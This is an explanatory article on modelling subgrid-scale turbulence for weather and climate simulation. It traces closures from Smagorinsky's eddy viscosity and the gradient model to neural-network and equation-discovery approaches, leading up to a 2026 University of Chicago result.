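# How University of Chicago scientists combined AI and physics to model turbulence

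## The announcement, and why small eddies need a model

On 10 February 2026, Karan Jakhar, Yifei Guan and Pedram Hassanzadeh published *Analytical and AI-Discovered Stable, Accurate, and Generalizable Subgrid-Scale Closure for Geophysical Turbulence* in *Physical Review Letters*. The paper gives an equation for the effect of small eddies on large ones in two-dimensional turbulence. The researchers found the equation with an algorithm that searches simulation data for short formulas, then derived it by hand. Hassanzadeh, the senior author, is an associate professor of geophysical sciences and of computational and applied mathematics at the University of Chicago, where Jakhar was a visiting PhD student and Guan a postdoctoral researcher. Jakhar had posted a first version online on 5 September 2025. The university announced the result on 12 February 2026 in a news story, *Scientists pair AI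 and human knowledge to tackle notoriously difficult physics question*. The US National Science Foundation and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences funded the work.

Turbulence is irregular, swirling fluid motion in which eddies of many sizes interact. Ocean currents, the surface of the sun and the smoke from a forest fire are turbulent. A computer model of the atmosphere or the ocean divides the fluid into cells and computes one set of values for each cell. The model leaves out eddies smaller than a cell, but these push on the larger eddies and exchange energy with them, so modellers use a formula to represent their effects. In their preprint, Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh (2025) call the shortcomings of such formulas the main source of epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty from incomplete knowledge) in climate projections and weather forecasts, especially for extreme events.

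### The equations of fluid motion

Physicists have had the equations for turbulent flow since the nineteenth century. For a fluid that does not compress, the Navier–Stokes equations are

∇·u = 0

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here u is the velocity at each point and time, p is the pressure divided by the density, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is any outside force that stirs the flow. According to the upper equation, as much fluid enters any small volume as leaves it. The lower equation is Newton's second law for a parcel of fluid. The parcel's acceleration, on the left, equals the forces on it per unit of mass, on the right.

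The difficulty comes from the term (u·∇)u, which describes how the flow carries its own velocity along. This term multiplies velocity by itself. Multiplying a wave that has *a* ripples per metre by one that has *b* produces waves with *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* ripples per metre. Eddies of two sizes therefore produce motion at other sizes, and energy that enters the flow at one scale spreads to the rest. The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson wrote in verse in 1922 that "big whorls have little whorls that feed on their velocity".

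Viscosity counters this spreading because it smooths out small eddies fastest. The Reynolds number, Re = UL/ν, compares the two effects, where U is a typical speed, L is the size of the large eddies, and ν is the kinematic viscosity. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *the new frontier of fluid turbulence simulations 35 trillion grid points* (2026) gives paint poured from a bucket as an example of a flow with a low Reynolds number, and rainfall within a storm as an example of one with a high Reynolds number.

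Kinetic energy and enstrophy also describe how vigorous a flow is. The kinetic energy per unit of mass is half the square of the velocity, averaged over the flow. Enstrophy is half the square of the vorticity, averaged the same way. Vorticity, written ω, measures how fast the fluid spins at a point; in a flat flow with velocity u in the x direction and v in the y direction, ω = ∂v/∂x − ∂u/∂y. Small eddies account for a much larger share of the enstrophy than of the energy, because a small eddy spins faster than a large one moving at the same speed.

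### The cost of computing every eddy

The most direct way to use the equations is to solve them on a grid fine enough for the smallest eddies, a method called direct numerical simulation (DNS). The computing power it needs depends on the range of eddy sizes, which researchers can estimate using the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov's 1941 theory.

In three dimensions, energy passes from large eddies to smaller ones at a steady rate ε. An eddy of size ℓ and speed u_ℓ passes on energy at a rate of about u_ℓ³/ℓ, which must equal ε at every size. The eddy's speed is therefore proportional to ℓ^(1/3), and its Reynolds number, u_ℓ ℓ/ν, is proportional to ℓ^(4/3). This number is Re for the largest eddies, of size L, and drops to about 1 for the smallest, which viscosity damps out. If ℓ is the size of the smallest eddies, (L/ℓ)^(4/3) is about Re, so the ratio of largest to smallest size, L/ℓ,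 is about Re^(3/4).

A grid that covers the whole range of eddy sizes needs roughly Re^(3/4) points in each of three directions, where Re is the Reynolds number. *Data-driven modeling of multiscale phenomena with applications to fluid turbulence* (Choi, Ugliotti and colleagues, 2026) puts Re between 10¹⁰ and 10¹² for atmospheric jets and ocean currents. The grid therefore needs about 10^7.5 points per direction at the lower figure, or 3 × 10²² in total, and about 10⁹ per direction at the upper figure, or 10²⁷ in total. The computer has to update every point at each time step.

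The largest three-dimensional DNS so far falls far short of this. A team under P. K. Yeung of the Georgia Institute of Technology ran it on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 32,768 points in each direction, or about 3.5 × 10¹³ in all. Even the lower estimate for the atmosphere is about a billion times larger. The flow was also a simplified one in a cube, and the team used the full resolution only in short bursts, each of which started from a longer and coarser run. (The laboratory gives a Reynolds number of 2,500 for the simulation, but Yeung calculates that figure from the Taylor scale, a length between the largest and smallest eddies, so it does not compare with 10¹⁰.)

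### Filtering and the subgrid stress

In a large-eddy simulation, or LES, the computer follows only the large eddies, on a much coarser grid. To find out which equations the large eddies obey, one smooths the Navier–Stokes equations with a filter. The filter replaces the velocity at each point by a weighted average of the velocities around it:

ū(x) = ∫ G(r) u(x − r) dr

The weights G add up to 1. Their spread sets the filter width Δ, and the average smooths away eddies smaller than Δ. In the Chicago work, Δ is twice the LES grid spacing. G is often a bell-shaped Gaussian curve with variance Δ²/12, the same as for a plain average over a length Δ. The bar marks a filtered quantity, and the subgrid part, u′ = u − ū, is what the filter removes.

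Most of the equation passes through the filter without trouble. With the same weights everywhere, the average of a derivative is the derivative of the average, so ∂u/∂t turns into ∂ū/∂t, and the pressure, viscosity and forcing terms keep their form. The exception is the term in which velocity multiplies itself. For the velocity component uᵢ one can write it as ∂(uᵢuⱼ)/∂xⱼ, where i and j stand for directions and a repeated index means a sum over all directions. The filter turns it into ∂[filtered(uᵢuⱼ)]/∂xⱼ. An LES has no access to the filtered product. It has only the separate filtered velocities, whose product is ūᵢūⱼ. Writing the filtered product as ūᵢūⱼ plus a remainder, and moving the remainder to the right, gives the equation for the large eddies:

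∂ūᵢ/∂t + ∂(ūᵢūⱼ)/∂xⱼ = −∂p̄/∂xᵢ + ν∇²ūᵢ + f̄ᵢ − ∂τᵢⱼ/∂xⱼ

τᵢⱼ = filtered(uᵢuⱼ) − ūᵢūⱼ

The remainder τᵢⱼ is the subgrid stress, which accounts for the whole effect of the unresolved eddies on the resolved flow. In two dimensions, its three distinct components are τ₁₁, τ₂₂ and τ₁₂, which equals τ₂₁.

The resolved flow does not determine the stress. Suppose half the fluid in a grid cell moves at speed 1 and the other half at speed 3. The average speed is 2, the average of the squares is 5 and the square of the average is 4, so the stress is 5 − 4 = 1. If all the fluid moves at speed 2, the average is still 2 but the stress is 0. An LES that stores only the average speed for this cell cannot distinguish the two cases. *Cascades and transitions in turbulent flows* (Alexakis and Biferale, 2018) describes the filtered equation as "exact but not closed", meaning that it involves no approximation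 but contains more unknowns than equations. A closure is a formula that supplies τᵢⱼ from the resolved flow, so that the computer can solve the equation.

How much of the stress can be recovered from the resolved flow depends on the filter. In *Learning Closed-form Equations for Subgrid-scale Closures from High-fidelity Data*, an earlier paper from the same group, Jakhar, Guan and colleagues (2023) distinguish two operations that people often confuse. Gaussian filtering weakens the small eddies without erasing them, and can in principle be reversed on the original fine grid. Coarse-graining, the transfer to the LES grid, discards everything finer than that grid can represent. The resolved flow therefore keeps much of the information about the stress, but not all of it. The paper also points out that different filters give different stresses for the same flow, so each closure is specific to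 a filter.

Where DNS is feasible, researchers can obtain the exact stress. They compute all the eddies, form the products uᵢuⱼ, filter both the products and the velocities, and put the results on the coarse grid. This is called filtered DNS, and it gives the values a perfect LES would produce. The Chicago group used LES grids 4 to 64 times coarser than the DNS grid in each direction, or 16 to 4,096 times fewer points in two dimensions.

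### Energy transfer and backscatter

The subgrid stress also controls how energy passes between the resolved and the unresolved eddies. Multiplying the filtered equation by ūᵢ gives a budget for the energy of the resolved flow. The stress term then splits in two. One part only moves resolved energy from place to place. The other removes it from the resolved flow at the rate

P = −τᵢⱼSᵢⱼ, with Sᵢⱼ = ½(∂ūᵢ/∂xⱼ + ∂ūⱼ/∂xᵢ)

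where S, the resolved strain rate, measures how quickly the large eddies stretch and shear the fluid. P is the energy transfer, and it has a value at every point. Where P is positive, the large eddies lose energy to the small ones, much as they would to friction. Where P is negative, energy flows from the unresolved eddies back into the resolved flow, which researchers call backscatter.

In two dimensions the formula has a consequence for anyone who designs a closure. Because the fluid does not compress, S₂₂ = −S₁₁, and the transfer reduces to

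P = −(τ₁₁ − τ₂₂)S₁₁ − 2τ₁₂S₁₂

The energy transfer depends on τ₁₁ and τ₂₂ only through their difference. The two remaining products can also have opposite signs and cancel. A closure may therefore reproduce each component of the stress closely and still get the energy transfer badly wrong.

Backscatter also occurs in three dimensions. *Discovery of Sparse Invariant Subgrid-Scale Closures via Dissipation-Controlled Training* (2026) describes energy in three-dimensional flows as moving mostly from large to small scales, with local exchanges in both directions. Choi and colleagues write that backscatter is particularly pronounced in two dimensions, so a closure that leaves it out omits more of the physics.

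### Two dimensions and three

The reason is that a flat flow has a second conservation law. In three dimensions, the flow can stretch a vortex along its axis, which makes it spin faster. This can't happen in a flat flow, because every vortex axis points straight out of the plane. Apart from the effects of viscosity, drag and forcing, each parcel of fluid keeps its vorticity as it moves, so the flow as a whole conserves enstrophy as well as energy.

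Together the two laws restrict where energy can go. Physicists label eddy sizes by a wavenumber k, which is large for small eddies, and the enstrophy at each wavenumber is k² times the energy there. Suppose a flow starts with 1 unit of energy, all at k = 2, and therefore 4 units of enstrophy. If the eddies interact until all the energy is in eddies twice as large (k = 1) or half as large (k = 4), the only division that preserves both totals puts 0.8 units of energy in the large eddies and 0.2 in the small ones. Most of the enstrophy goes to the small eddies, which get 3.2 units, while the large ones get 0.8. *Zonal Flows and Turbulence in Fluids and Plasmas* (2015) traces this kind of reasoning to the meteorologist Ragnar Fjørtoft in 1953 and the physicist Robert Kraichnan in 1967. Kraichnan developed it into a theory in which energy moves towards large eddies, in an inverse cascade, while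 enstrophy moves towards small ones, in a direct cascade.

No comparable proof exists for three-dimensional turbulence. Alexakis and Biferale stress that experiments and simulations show energy passing to small scales, but nobody has derived this from the equations. In two dimensions, energy flows to larger scales and would keep building up in the largest eddies, so simulations usually include a drag force that removes energy at large scales and lets the flow reach a steady state.

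Two-dimensional turbulence also takes far less computation. The ratio of the forcing scale to the smallest scale grows only as the square root of the Reynolds number (Re), and a flat grid has two directions, so the number of grid points grows roughly in proportion to Re. In their 2023 paper, Jakhar and colleagues ran a direct numerical simulation (DNS) of a flow with a Reynolds number of 100,000 using 2,048 points on each side, about four million in all. Researchers can therefore compute the true answer and check a closure against it, which they cannot do for the real atmosphere.

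The atmosphere and the ocean resemble two-dimensional flows partly because they are very thin compared with the radius of the Earth. *On the local anisotropy of quasi-two-dimensional forced shallow flow* (2026) gives this as the reason studies of large-scale circulation often use two-dimensional approximations. The Earth's rotation and the layering of light fluid over dense fluid restrict the motion further. At large scales, these two effects lead to what *An Introduction to Large Deviations and Equilibrium Statistical Mechanics for Turbulent Flows* (2017) describes as a quasi-geostrophic regime. In this regime the velocity is purely horizontal, and the flow carries along a quantity called potential vorticity, much as a two-dimensional flow carries vorticity. At smaller scales the regime breaks down, and the directions in which energy moves become more complicated.

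Backscatter also occurs outside idealised flat flows. *Towards bridging the gap between data-driven and theoretical turbulence closures* (2026) maps the energy transfer near the ocean surface in CM2.6, a high-resolution climate model. For a coarser grid that resolves only some of the ocean's eddies, the missing eddies, on balance, feed energy to the resolved ones. A closure for such a grid has to add energy to the simulated flow as well as remove it.

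### Three demands on a closure

Researchers test closures in two ways. In an offline (*a priori*) test, they feed the closure velocities from filtered DNS and compare its output with the exact stress, without running a new simulation. In an online (*a posteriori*) test, they build the closure into an LES, run the simulation, and compare the resulting flow with filtered DNS. The online test is harder to pass because at each step the closure works from a flow that its own earlier errors have altered.

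In their 2025 preprint, Jakhar and colleagues set out three requirements for an ideal closure. One is that it should reproduce the detailed pattern of the subgrid stress. The usual offline measure of this is the correlation between the predicted and exact stress maps, which is 1 when the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Correlation doesn't measure overall size, so a closure that gave exactly half the true stress everywhere would still score 1.

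The closure should also reproduce the transfers of energy and enstrophy between resolved and unresolved eddies. For energy, it should capture both the drain to small scales and the backscatter, which give P opposite signs. The formula for P in two dimensions shows that a closure can reproduce the stress pattern and still get the energy transfer wrong.

The remaining demand is that an LES run online with the closure stay stable and have the same statistics as the DNS. Stable means that its velocities do not grow without limit until the computation breaks down. Statistics are the fair comparison over a long run because turbulence is chaotic, and small differences grow until two simulations of the same flow no longer agree eddy by eddy. The statistics the authors name are the energy and enstrophy spectra, which give the amount of each quantity in eddies of every size, and for weather and climate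 also the frequency of rare, extreme events. They wrote in 2025 that the field still lacked a framework for developing closures that satisfy all three demands.

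## Models written by hand, 1963 to the 1990s

Modellers have written two kinds of closure. Functional closures model the effect of the small eddies on the energy budget of the large ones, usually by adding friction. Structural closures approximate the subgrid stress itself. By the 1990s, functional closures gave stable simulations but represented the stress poorly. Structural closures were accurate in offline tests, but simulations that used them became unstable.

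### Small eddies as friction

Smagorinsky (1963), in *General Circulation Experiments With the Primitive Equations*, introduced one of the earliest and most used functional closures while modelling the circulation of the atmosphere. He later developed large-eddy simulation with Douglas Lilly and James Deardorff, according to NOAA's *Joseph Smagorinsky*, a profile by the US weather and ocean agency. His closure gives the fluid an extra viscosity, νₑ, that varies with the resolved flow:

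τᵢⱼ = −2νₑSᵢⱼ

νₑ = (CₛΔ)²|S|, with |S| = √(2SᵢⱼSᵢⱼ)

S is the resolved strain rate and Cₛ is a constant. The formula omits the part of the stress that, like pressure, pushes equally in all directions, because modellers can add it to the pressure term.

MITgcm's *Eddy Viscosity*, a chapter in the manual of an ocean and atmosphere model, explains the reasoning behind the formula. In a three-dimensional flow, energy reaches the smallest eddies at a rate ε. If an eddy viscosity νₑ removes the energy at the same rate, then ε is about νₑ|S|². In Kolmogorov's theory, the size of the smallest eddies is proportional to νₑ^(3/4)/ε^(1/4), and substituting for ε gives (νₑ/|S|)^(1/2). An LES can only represent eddies down to about the size Δ. Making the size of the smallest eddies proportional to Δ gives νₑ proportional to Δ²|S|, which is Smagorinsky's formula.

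Putting the closure into the formula for the energy transfer gives

P = −τᵢⱼSᵢⱼ = 2νₑSᵢⱼSᵢⱼ = νₑ|S|²

This is never negative as long as νₑ is not negative, so the large eddies lose energy wherever the flow has any strain, and backscatter cannot occur.

Deardorff ran an early test in *A numerical study of three-dimensional turbulent channel flow at large Reynolds numbers*. He simulated flow between two parallel walls with only 6,720 grid intervals and an eddy viscosity based on the local deformation of the flow. Agreement with laboratory measurements ranged from good to marginal.

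Lilly proposed a value of about 0.17 for Cₛ in 1967, and Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh used it in their 2025 comparisons. Modellers of real flows have used very different values. In the notation above, the ranges that MITgcm lists correspond to a Cₛ of about 0.06 to 0.29 for the atmosphere and 0.7 to 1.3 for the ocean, measured against the grid spacing. Because the viscosity is proportional to the square of Cₛ, the highest of these values gives 400 times as much viscosity as the lowest on the same grid and in the same flow.

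Smagorinsky's argument rests on energy moving to small scales, which is the wrong picture for a flat flow. Cecil Leith repeated it for two dimensions, where enstrophy moves to small scales instead. An eddy viscosity removes enstrophy at a rate of about νₑ|∇ω̄|², where ∇ω̄ is the gradient of the resolved vorticity. The matching size of the smallest eddies is proportional to (νₑ/|∇ω̄|)^(1/3), and setting it in proportion to Δ gives

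νₑ = (CₗΔ)³|∇ω̄|

Because the ocean is only approximately two-dimensional, errors near the grid scale can take the form of water converging and spreading horizontally with little spin. The Leith viscosity depends only on vorticity, so it barely damps these errors. MITgcm offers an additional term to damp them, but according to its manual, the physical justification for this term is unclear.

### Setting the constant from the flow

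Germano, Piomelli and colleagues (1990) observed in *A dynamic subgrid-scale eddy viscosity model* that no single constant suits rotating flows, sheared flows, flows near walls and flows just becoming turbulent. So their method, which they published in a journal in 1991 and which became known as the dynamic procedure, calculates the constant during the simulation from the eddies that the LES resolves.

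The simulation first smooths its own velocity field again with a wider "test" filter, of width Δₜ. An LES on this coarser level would need its own subgrid stress, Tᵢⱼ. The computer knows neither Tᵢⱼ nor τᵢⱼ, but it can calculate the difference between Tᵢⱼ and the test-filtered τᵢⱼ exactly, because the unknown products cancel:

Dᵢⱼ = Tᵢⱼ − test(τᵢⱼ) = test(ūᵢūⱼ) − test(ūᵢ)test(ūⱼ)

The procedure then assumes that Smagorinsky's formula holds at both widths with the same coefficient C, which stands for Cₛ². Apart from the pressure-like part, this gives

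Dᵢⱼ = C Mᵢⱼ, with Mᵢⱼ = 2 test(Δ²|S|Sᵢⱼ) − 2Δₜ²|Sₜ|Sₜ,ᵢⱼ

where Sₜ is the strain rate of the test-filtered flow. In three dimensions these are five equations for one unknown, so no single C satisfies them all. The usual choice is the C with the smallest squared error, C = ⟨DᵢⱼMᵢⱼ⟩/⟨MₖₗMₖₗ⟩, where the angle brackets mean an average over the flow or over directions in which its statistics do not change.

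Jiménez (1995), in *On why dynamic subgrid-scale models work*, called the method remarkably successful and partly explained why. The calculated viscosity depends on the energy in the smallest resolved eddies, so it correctly vanishes where the flow is smooth, whereas a model with a fixed constant keeps damping the flow there.

Without the averaging, C is often negative. Ghosal, Lund and Moin (1992), in *A local dynamic model for large eddy simulation*, pointed out that this is physically reasonable. A negative C means a negative viscosity, which is backscatter, and DNS had shown that the transfers to small and large scales are similar in size, with slightly more going to the small scales. But simulations with a negative C became unstable, because once C turned negative in some region it stayed negative for a long time, and the velocities there grew exponentially. In a real fluid, backscatter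 stops when the small eddies run out of energy, but Smagorinsky's formula does not account for how much energy they have.

Ghosal and his co-authors added a separate equation to track the energy of the small eddies. Any energy that the resolved flow gains by backscatter comes from the small eddies, so the total cannot grow. When they ran this version on decaying turbulence, C was roughly normally distributed with a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.15, which implies a negative viscosity at around 43 per cent of points. The simulation was stable, but simpler versions that ruled out backscatter gave better results, and they recommended those for practical use.

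Most users adopted one of the simpler options. In *A Lagrangian dynamic subgrid-scale model of turbulence*, Meneveau, Lund and Cabot (1994) averaged along the paths of fluid parcels for long enough to keep the model purely dissipative. Another common fix is positive clipping, which sets νₑ to zero wherever the procedure makes it negative. Since P = νₑ|S|², backscatter occurs exactly where νₑ is negative, so clipping removes all of it and leaves the energy transfer to small scales in place. The Chicago group applied positive clipping to the dynamic Smagorinsky and dynamic Leith closures that it compared with its own equation.

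### What the friction models get wrong

An eddy-viscosity model always aligns the stress with the strain at every point. Prakash, Jansen and Evans (2022), in *Optimal Clipping of Structural Subgrid Stress Closures for Large Eddy Simulation*, note that offline tests have generally found no such alignment in the true stress. Jakhar and colleagues report that the resulting correlation between the modelled and true stress is below 0.5.

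Even with a low correlation, and so an inaccurate stress, an LES can reproduce the energy spectrum of turbulence that has the same statistics in all directions, as long as the closure removes energy at the right rate. Errors in the stress matter more near walls, where large eddies dominate the shear and an eddy-viscosity closure needs a finer grid to give accurate results.

The more serious complaint for weather and climate is that eddy-viscosity closures often damp the flow too much, removing too much energy and returning none of it. According to the 2025 preprint by Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh, this also makes models represent extreme events less well. In a two-dimensional test flow, these events are the rare, very strong vortices in the tails of the vorticity distribution.

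Part of this fault lies in the constants rather than the formulas. In three dimensions, Lilly's argument ties Cₛ to a measured property of turbulence, but the two-dimensional constants remained largely empirical for decades. Guan and Hassanzadeh (2025), in *Semi-analytical eddy-viscosity and backscattering closures for 2D geophysical turbulence*, derived them from the energy spectrum of the enstrophy cascade, E(k) = Aη^(2/3)k⁻³, where η is the rate of enstrophy loss and A is measured from DNS. For the Leith closure, this gives Cₗ = 1/(π√A). In most of their flows A was close to 2, so Cₗ is about 0.22, with Δ equal to one grid spacing. Simulations with these constants outperformed the dynamic Leith and dynamic Smagorinsky closures, especially in the tails. A closure that also returns energy to the large eddies captured the tails better still. Eddy viscosity can therefore do better than the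 dynamic closures, so a model that outperforms them has not necessarily outperformed the best eddy-viscosity closure.

### The gradient model

In the structural tradition, modelers start from the definition of the stress and ask how much of it the resolved flow determines. Anthony Leonard answered this in 1975 with a series expansion, and Clark, Ferziger and Reynolds developed and tested the resulting closure later in the decade. For their 1977 report, *Evaluation of subgrid-scale turbulence models using a fully simulated turbulent flow*, they computed a complete turbulent flow on a grid with 64 points on a side to get an exact answer to compare closures against. The closure has several names, including Clark's model and the nonlinear gradient model.

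Jakhar and colleagues give the derivation for a velocity u that varies in one direction, x. A Taylor expansion replaces the velocity at a distance r, which enters the filter's weighted average, by the velocity and its derivatives at the point itself:

u(x − r) = u − r ∂u/∂x + ½r² ∂²u/∂x² − …

Averaging each term with the filter's weights G(r) leaves only three numbers to work out up to this order. The weights add up to 1. The average of r is 0, because the filter is symmetric. The average of r² is the variance of the filter, Δ²/12. The filtered velocity is therefore

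ū = u + (Δ²/24) ∂²u/∂x² + terms of order Δ⁴

The same rule applies to u². Since the second derivative of u² is 2(∂u/∂x)² + 2u ∂²u/∂x²,

filtered(u²) = u² + (Δ²/12)[(∂u/∂x)² + u ∂²u/∂x²] + …

Squaring the expression for ū gives

ū² = u² + (Δ²/12) u ∂²u/∂x² + …

The stress is the difference between the two, in which everything cancels except (Δ²/12)(∂u/∂x)². This still contains the unfiltered velocity, which an LES does not have. But ∂u/∂x and ∂ū/∂x differ only by a term of order Δ², so exchanging them adds an error of order Δ⁴, no larger than the terms already dropped. With more directions and components, the result is

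τᵢⱼ = (Δ²/12) (∂ūᵢ/∂xₖ)(∂ūⱼ/∂xₖ)

with a sum over k. This is NGM2, the gradient model cut off after its second-order term.

The coefficient does not depend on the viscosity, the Reynolds number or the forcing, and needs no tuning. The 1/12 is the variance of a plain average over a length Δ, divided by Δ². A Gaussian filter gives the same number only because its users choose its width to match. Applying a Gaussian filter and then a plain average adds the two variances and gives 1/6. The derivation also works for the product of any two filtered quantities, so replacing one velocity with temperature gives a closure for the heat that small eddies carry.

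A sharp spectral cutoff has no such expansion. This filter deletes all waves shorter than some limit and keeps the rest. Its weights in space are proportional to sin(πr/h)/r, where h is the LES grid spacing, so they oscillate and decay only as 1/r. Multiplying them by r² gives oscillations that grow with r, so the average of r², which would set the series' coefficient, has no definite value. The gradient model also works by partly undoing the filter's smoothing, and it can't restore small eddies that a cutoff has erased rather than weakened.

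The model is accurate where the flow is smooth on the scale of the filter, but it underestimates the stress where the flow is not. If the velocity rises steadily from 1 to 3 across a filter width, its gradient is 2/Δ, and the model gives a stress of (Δ²/12)(2/Δ)² = 1/3, which is exactly right when the filter is a plain average. If the velocity instead jumps from 1 to 3 halfway across, the filtered velocity at the jump has the same gradient, so the model again gives 1/3, but the true stress is 1.

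### Leonard, cross and Reynolds stresses

Leonard also split the stress into parts, by writing each velocity as a resolved part ū plus a subgrid part u′ and multiplying out the product. Two of Leonard's original parts changed when an observer moved past the flow at a steady speed, which a physical stress should not do. Massimo Germano removed this defect in 1986 with the version now in use, τ = L + C + R:

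Lᵢⱼ = filtered(ūᵢūⱼ) − filtered(ūᵢ)filtered(ūⱼ)

Cᵢⱼ = filtered(ūᵢu′ⱼ) + filtered(u′ᵢūⱼ) − filtered(ūᵢ)filtered(u′ⱼ) − filtered(u′ᵢ)filtered(ūⱼ)

Rᵢⱼ = filtered(u′ᵢu′ⱼ) − filtered(u′ᵢ)filtered(u′ⱼ)

The Leonard stress L comes from resolved eddies interacting with one another. The cross stress C comes from resolved eddies interacting with unresolved ones. The Reynolds stress R comes from unresolved eddies interacting among themselves and affecting the resolved flow.

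In the two-dimensional flows that Jakhar and colleagues examined with Gaussian and plain-average filters, the Leonard stress was the largest part of the subgrid stress, followed by the cross stress and then the Reynolds stress. The Reynolds stress became more important as the filter widened. The Taylor expansion explains the ranking. The Leonard stress starts at order Δ², and because the subgrid velocity u′ is itself of order Δ², the cross stress starts at Δ⁴ and the Reynolds stress at Δ⁶. The gradient model is the leading term of the Leonard stress alone, so it can match most of the stress pattern while leaving out every interaction that involves an unresolved eddy.

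Jorge Bardina's scale-similarity model, from the early 1980s, uses the Leonard part, L, more directly, as an estimate of the whole stress. It assumes that the largest unresolved eddies resemble the smallest resolved ones, and it calculates L by filtering the resolved flow a second time.

### High correlation, failed simulations

The gradient model reached correlations above 0.9 with the true stress in offline tests, but LES with the same model became numerically unstable in online tests. Researchers reported this repeatedly during the 1990s, mostly for three-dimensional flows.

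The explanations centred on energy. With no forcing and no flow through the boundaries, the energy of the resolved flow changes only through viscosity, which removes it, and the transfer P. Prakash and colleagues use this balance to show how a closure can fail. If the model's backscatter adds more energy over the whole flow than viscosity and the model's drain to small scales together remove, the resolved energy grows. Structural models also tend to drain too little energy overall, even where their pattern of transfer is right, and the excess collects in the smallest resolved eddies.

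The one-dimensional formula shows where the growth comes from. The force that the gradient model exerts on the flow is

−∂τ/∂x = −(Δ²/6)(∂ū/∂x)(∂²ū/∂x²)

This has the form of a viscous force with a viscosity of −(Δ²/6)∂ū/∂x. Where the flow converges, ∂ū/∂x is negative, so the viscosity is positive and ripples die out. Where the flow spreads apart, the viscosity is negative and ripples grow, with the shortest growing fastest. An incompressible fluid that stretches in one direction must contract in another, so in a real flow the model damps and amplifies ripples at the same point. In two dimensions the two effects cancel and the model transfers no energy, a result that became central to later work on learned equations. Jakhar and colleagues caution that the exact causes of the three-dimensional instabilities remain unclear.

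Clark and his co-authors had proposed a remedy in the 1970s, the mixed model, which adds a Smagorinsky term to the gradient term:

τᵢⱼ = (Δ²/12)(∂ūᵢ/∂xₖ)(∂ūⱼ/∂xₖ) − 2(C_GΔ)²|S|Sᵢⱼ

The gradient term supplies the pattern and the friction term removes energy. The constant C_G is difficult to set. If it is too small, the simulation is unstable, and if it is too large, the friction delays or distorts the change from smooth to turbulent flow. In the 1990s, researchers including Bert Vreman set C_G with the dynamic procedure. *Neural network-based modelling of unresolved stresses in a turbulent reacting flow* (2019) summarises the tests of Vreman's version on a mixing layer, where two streams slide past each other. Vreman's version outperformed the dynamic Smagorinsky model and matched a mixed model built on scale similarity with less computation.

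Other remedies removed the backscatter directly. One can clip the gradient model by setting its whole stress to zero wherever it gives a negative P. This keeps the simulation stable but discards the stress pattern at those points. Another method, regularisation, splits the gradient term into components and drops the ones that produce backscatter. Prakash and colleagues later worked out the smallest change to the stress that eliminates backscatter. Wherever P is negative, it subtracts

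λSᵢⱼ, with λ = τₖₗSₖₗ/(SₖₗSₖₗ)

This is an eddy-viscosity term with viscosity λ/2, so the minimal correction is a mixed model whose constant adjusts at each point. All of these methods lower the correlation with the true stress, and the last is designed to lower it the least.

These fixes help less in two dimensions. The gradient model's P is zero everywhere in a two-dimensional flow, so clipping and the minimal correction, which act only where P is negative, leave the model unchanged. A mixed model adds damping, but all of its energy transfer then comes from the friction term, which produces no backscatter.

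## Equations learned from data, 2018 to 2024, and why they failed

Filtered DNS gives the exact subgrid stress alongside the resolved flow, so researchers can treat a closure as a fitting problem. In 2003, Sarghini and colleagues used a neural network only to set the Smagorinsky coefficient. From about 2018, several groups trained networks to supply the whole subgrid term in two-dimensional and ocean flows. From 2020, others used algorithms that return a short formula instead. The formula they found was essentially the gradient model of the 1970s and, like that model, it made simulations unstable.

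### Neural networks as closures

A neural network is a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights to bring the network's output close to known answers, usually by reducing the mean squared error.

For two-dimensional flows, researchers often work with vorticity instead of velocity. This removes the pressure and leaves a single equation, here without forcing or drag:

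∂ω̄/∂t + ū·∇ω̄ = ν∇²ω̄ + Π

Π = ū·∇ω̄ − filtered(u·∇ω)

Π is the rate at which the unresolved eddies change the resolved vorticity. It is obtained by differentiating the subgrid stress, so a network can predict one number at each point instead of the three components of the stress.

In *Sub-grid modelling for two-dimensional turbulence using neural networks* (2018), Maulik, San and colleagues used a neural network to predict Π at each point from 20 inputs. Eighteen were the vorticity and the streamfunction (a quantity whose gradients give the velocity) at the point and its eight neighbours. The other two were |S| and |∇ω̄|, which set the viscosity in the Smagorinsky and Leith closures. The network had two hidden layers of 50 units each, and its training and validation data came from five snapshots of a flow with a Reynolds number of 32,000.

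Maulik and his co-authors also set Π to zero wherever its sign differed from that of ∇²ω̄. Π acts like an ordinary viscous term, νₑ∇²ω̄ with a positive νₑ, where the signs agree, but it sharpens contrasts in vorticity where they differ. The rule therefore removes backscatter, as positive clipping does.

Guan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues rebuilt this network in *Stable a posteriori LES of 2D turbulence using convolutional neural networks* (2021). The LES became unstable without the rule, and with it the flow lost energy even faster than with the dynamic Smagorinsky closure. Their own closure was a convolutional network, a type that computer scientists developed for images. It took maps of the whole flow as input and had ten layers and 927,041 adjustable numbers.

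They tested it on decaying turbulence, which has no forcing, with an LES grid eight times coarser than the DNS grid in each direction. At a Reynolds number of 32,000, its predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the exact Π, compared with 0.86 for the smaller network and 0.55 for dynamic Smagorinsky. Simulations using it were stable without clipping and reproduced both the energy spectrum and the tails of the vorticity distribution. When the researchers removed the backscatter from its output, the results worsened to about the level of dynamic Smagorinsky.

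### Data, interpretation and extrapolation

Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh accept that some network closures meet all three of their criteria for an ideal closure. However, they object that the networks need many DNS snapshots for training, are hard to interpret, and extrapolate poorly to flows unlike the training data, such as flows with a much higher Reynolds number.

Guan and Hassanzadeh had documented the need for data themselves. In the 2021 study, Guan and colleagues trained the same network on different numbers of snapshots and ran an LES with each version:

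| Training snapshots | Correlation with Π, all points | Correlation, backscatter points only | Result of the LES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.78 | 0.63 | blew up |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.76 | blew up |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.89 | noisy, unrealistic flow in some runs |
| 30,000 | 0.92 | 0.91 | stable and accurate |
| 50,000 | 0.93 | 0.92 | stable and accurate |

The overall correlation, the usual offline score, was a poor guide to online stability because it differed by only 0.02 between a failed closure and a working one. A shortage of data harmed the backscatter most, and the researchers suspected that this caused the instabilities. They did not know why backscatter takes more data to learn, but it may be because it occurs less often.

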